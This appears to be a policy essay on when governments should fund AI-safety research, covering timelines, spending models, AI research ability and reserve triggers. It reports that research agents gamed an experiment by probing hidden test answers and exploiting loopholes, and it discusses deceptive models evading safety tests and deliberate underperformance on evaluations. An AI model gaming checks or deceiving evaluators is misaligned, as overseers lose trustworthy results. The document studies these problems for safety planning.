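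Some evidence points to earlier dates than Ord's. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, according to Fist and colleagues. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing the research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

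Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). As of August, Epoch AI's benchmarking had shown no recent speed-up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

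### Work that has to start early

Ord began a 2014 essay on timing with a reason to wait, which the essay calls nearsightedness. Someone who works on a distant risk may pick the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved later anyway with better tools. Ord thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

The reasons Ord's essay gives for starting early apply mostly to other kinds of work. Recruiting people, training them and working out which direction to take all make later work more productive. A cheap negative result can also do this. For example, Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders led a team to change direction. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, though Ord was least sure how much this reason mattered.

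More money can't shorten such a sequence much. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research. On that guess, doubling the breakthrough rate would take about ten times the money, and £40 million spread over four years would produce 2.6 times as much research as the same sum spent in one year.

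Training researchers takes even longer. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a student who starts a five-year doctorate now has about an 80 percent chance of finishing before it arrives. That chance is less than half on Kokotajlo's forecast. A government that takes both forecasts seriously might pay for some doctorates and spend more on retraining mathematicians and engineers, who could be useful within a year.

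Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason for early research, and Ord accepted this reason. If dangerous AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra project matters more. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose the world will have spent $5 billion on safety if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, but $50 billion if it arrives in 2038. An extra $1 million then adds ten times as much to the chance of success if AI arrives in 2028. Work aimed at 2028 is therefore the better investment unless AI is less than a tenth as likely to arrive then as in 2038.

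Cotton-Barratt tried this model with colleagues' estimates, treating AI within 20 years as "soon" and AI in the following 50 years as "later". They thought AI was about a fifth as likely to come soon as later, but that ten times as much work would eventually go into the later problem. They also thought it was clearer what would help if AI came soon. On these estimates, extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. In a second model, in which work on a problem attracts more work, extra work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. Only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and Cotton-Barratt warned that relying on a different person's figures could reverse the answer.

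Cook and Corlouer worked out yearly spending schedules for a foundation whose unspent money earns interest. Most of the best schedules spent between 5 and 35 percent of the capital each year, while funders at the time were spending at most 3 percent. The highest rate was for a world in which AI arrives around 2030 and is hard to make safe. They also added a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know AI is close and can spend much of what they have left. To their surprise, expecting an alarm made it best to spend more beforehand as well.

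Their model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent only about five minutes thinking about some of them. It also treats safety research as independent of AI capabilities, which leaves out the best reason for waiting. A government is quite different from a foundation because it can borrow money in an emergency and doesn't have to save up for one, though it would still need researchers who were trained beforehand.

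### How much research AI can already do

The case for waiting is stronger than it was in 2014. Later models will resemble dangerous ones more closely, and the price of any given level of capability is falling quickly. Most importantly, a pound spent two years from now might buy far more research if AI systems do the work.

METR rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours. Another year at that pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

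Mathematics has changed even faster. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. An Anthropic mathematician working with unreleased Claude models resolved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Alignment theorists who hope to benefit from waiting may therefore need access to unreleased models.

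OpenAI's results from October give an idea of the cost. The company set a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and 42 percent came with a complete computer-checked proof. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much, a full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, including the failures. Even the higher figure is about 3 percent of an average Alignment Project grant.

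A success rate of about 6 percent is excellent when there are 4,000 problems to try, but alignment theory probably has far fewer problems stated precisely enough for anyone to attempt a proof. A government that expects proofs to be cheap in 2028 should therefore pay people now to work out what needs proving.

Chen and colleagues also tested automated safety research directly by having AI agents fix alignment failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. Anthropic reports that they closed 85 percent of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers. But the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human's idea. In separate runs lasting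 a week, agents reduced all ten alignment failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Anthropic's April experiment shows how such work can go wrong. Agents were asked to find ways to train a strong model using a weaker one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how agents found hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, although they were supposed to learn from the weaker model's judgments. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

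Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Current models do this badly. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

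A likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America explains that this method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A government that waits for better models may therefore find that their judgment improves more slowly than their ability to write proofs.

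### Why success may not carry over to alignment

Much of alignment research has no test, like a proof checker or a benchmark, that an agent can use to check whether it has succeeded. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who worked at UK AISI, argue that the lack of such tests could lead people to trust a dangerous model even if the AI agents doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone.

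Researchers can't test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real danger. An AI agent can run the tests quickly, but nobody can reliably grade its judgment about what the results mean. Training it on human approval would teach it to produce arguments that people find convincing, so its remaining mistakes would tend to be ones that people miss.

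Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose five tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a deceptive model. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. But a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes all five fail raises this to about 1 in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be more common when copies of one model design all the tests.

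Other sciences recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. Alignment research may not have that chance, since the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model. People make the same kinds of mistakes, and they will have to judge much of this research whether or not AI produces it. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, now leads Resolution, which is betting on AI-assisted alignment research. That bet is compatible with the paper's position because Resolution concentrates on theory, where researchers have more ways to check an answer.

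The problem matters for timing because making models more capable is easier to measure than making them safe. If AI doubles δ from 0.2 to 0.4 but raises λ only from 0.1 to 0.15, the chance that safety research succeeds first falls from 33 to 27 percent. Waiting for better AI makes sense for searching over known fixes and proving theorems already stated. It makes much less sense for designing tests or working out how to check research that people can't easily judge, since automated research will depend on both.

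### Spending without betting on a date

A government could avoid choosing between now and later by funding a steady base of research and keeping some money in reserve until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Suppose the government has £100 million for five years, and Cook and Corlouer are right about diminishing returns. In the table, one unit of output is what £20 million buys in one ordinary year.

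| Plan | AI doesn't speed up research | AI triples research output in year five | Dangerous AI arrives after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20m every year | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| £12m every year, plus a £40m reserve spent in year five | 4.8 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| £100m in year one | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| £100m in year five | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0 |

Holding back a reserve does only slightly worse than steady spending if AI gives no help, and does better if AI makes research at least 1.7 times as productive in the fifth year. Saving everything would beat steady spending only if AI made research more than six times as productive. These results depend on how quickly returns diminish. At the end of Cook and Corlouer's range most favourable to saving, when AI triples output, saving everything scores 7.9, compared with 7.0 for steady spending and 8.3 for the mixed plan. The table also leaves out any benefit early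 research has for later work, which would favour the plans that start sooner.

Choosing the trigger is harder. METR's task lengths are easy to follow, but they are better evidence of how soon AI might become dangerous than of whether it can do good safety research. A second trigger, based on research ability, could release part of the reserve when experts find a certain share of AI-designed evaluations useful. The experts might judge these once a quarter, without knowing who or what designed them.

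The trigger also has to allow for delay. The Alignment Project's timetable ran 18 to 20 weeks from launch to the start of work. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would more than double in that time. If officials wanted the extra research under way when models could complete 200-hour tasks, they would have to release the money before models could complete 100-hour tasks. They could save several weeks by choosing the research teams beforehand and signing contracts that take effect when the trigger is met.

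AI Futures Project wants the government to measure AI capabilities to adjust limits on how companies use their compute. It warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform to avoid tighter limits. Companies would have less reason to do this if the measurements only triggered the release of grants, unless they expected to gain or lose money from it. Auditors would still need to test internal models, because a trigger based on public models could come months too late. A false alarm would do limited harm, since the government would spend the money on safety research earlier than planned.

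Chips may be scarce by the time officials release the reserve. Governments could buy options, which are contracts giving them the right to rent chips later at a fixed price. Suppose a government pays a 10 percent fee for the right to rent 2 million H100 hours at $2.95 an hour during the next two years. The hours would cost $5.9 million and the fee would be $590,000. If the market price rose by 40 percent, the option would save about $2.4 million before the fee. If the price fell, the government could let the option lapse and rent elsewhere. The contract should specify performance as well as the type of chip, in case researchers no longer want H100s by then.

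Britain already has something close to an option, because it can pause other projects on its public supercomputers for urgent national needs. It could state in advance that the safety trigger counts as such a need. Researchers whose projects are paused would lose computing time, so the government should give them those hours back later.

### What budget cycles allow

American agencies usually start planning their budgets about 18 months before the financial year begins. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time, from 27 hours to about 860, or five months of full-time work. An agency that waited for a trigger before asking for money would be planning for models that were long out of date by the time Congress voted. Congress would have to approve the reserve before the trigger occurs and let the agency carry unspent money over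 from year to year.

The American government already keeps a disaster fund that doesn't expire at the end of the year, and a presidential declaration makes the money available. In 2004 Congress also set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks, but it later moved some of that money to other programmes. Legislators would be tempted to do the same with a safety reserve, especially if the trigger weren't met for several years.

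Britain's 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29. These fixed budgets should suit a steady base of research, although they didn't save the Alignment Project's second round. The Treasury has a reserve, but it is meant for costs nobody could have foreseen, and the cost of responding to a trigger written down in advance is hard to describe as unforeseen. UK AISI would need to agree with the Treasury, before the trigger was met, how much money it would receive and how soon.

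Reserves are easier to defend if the law gives them an end date. If the trigger hadn't been met after five years, for example, half the money could go to the research base and the rest back to the Treasury. Ministers could also publish the latest measurements every quarter, so that legislators tempted to take the money could see how close AI was to the threshold.
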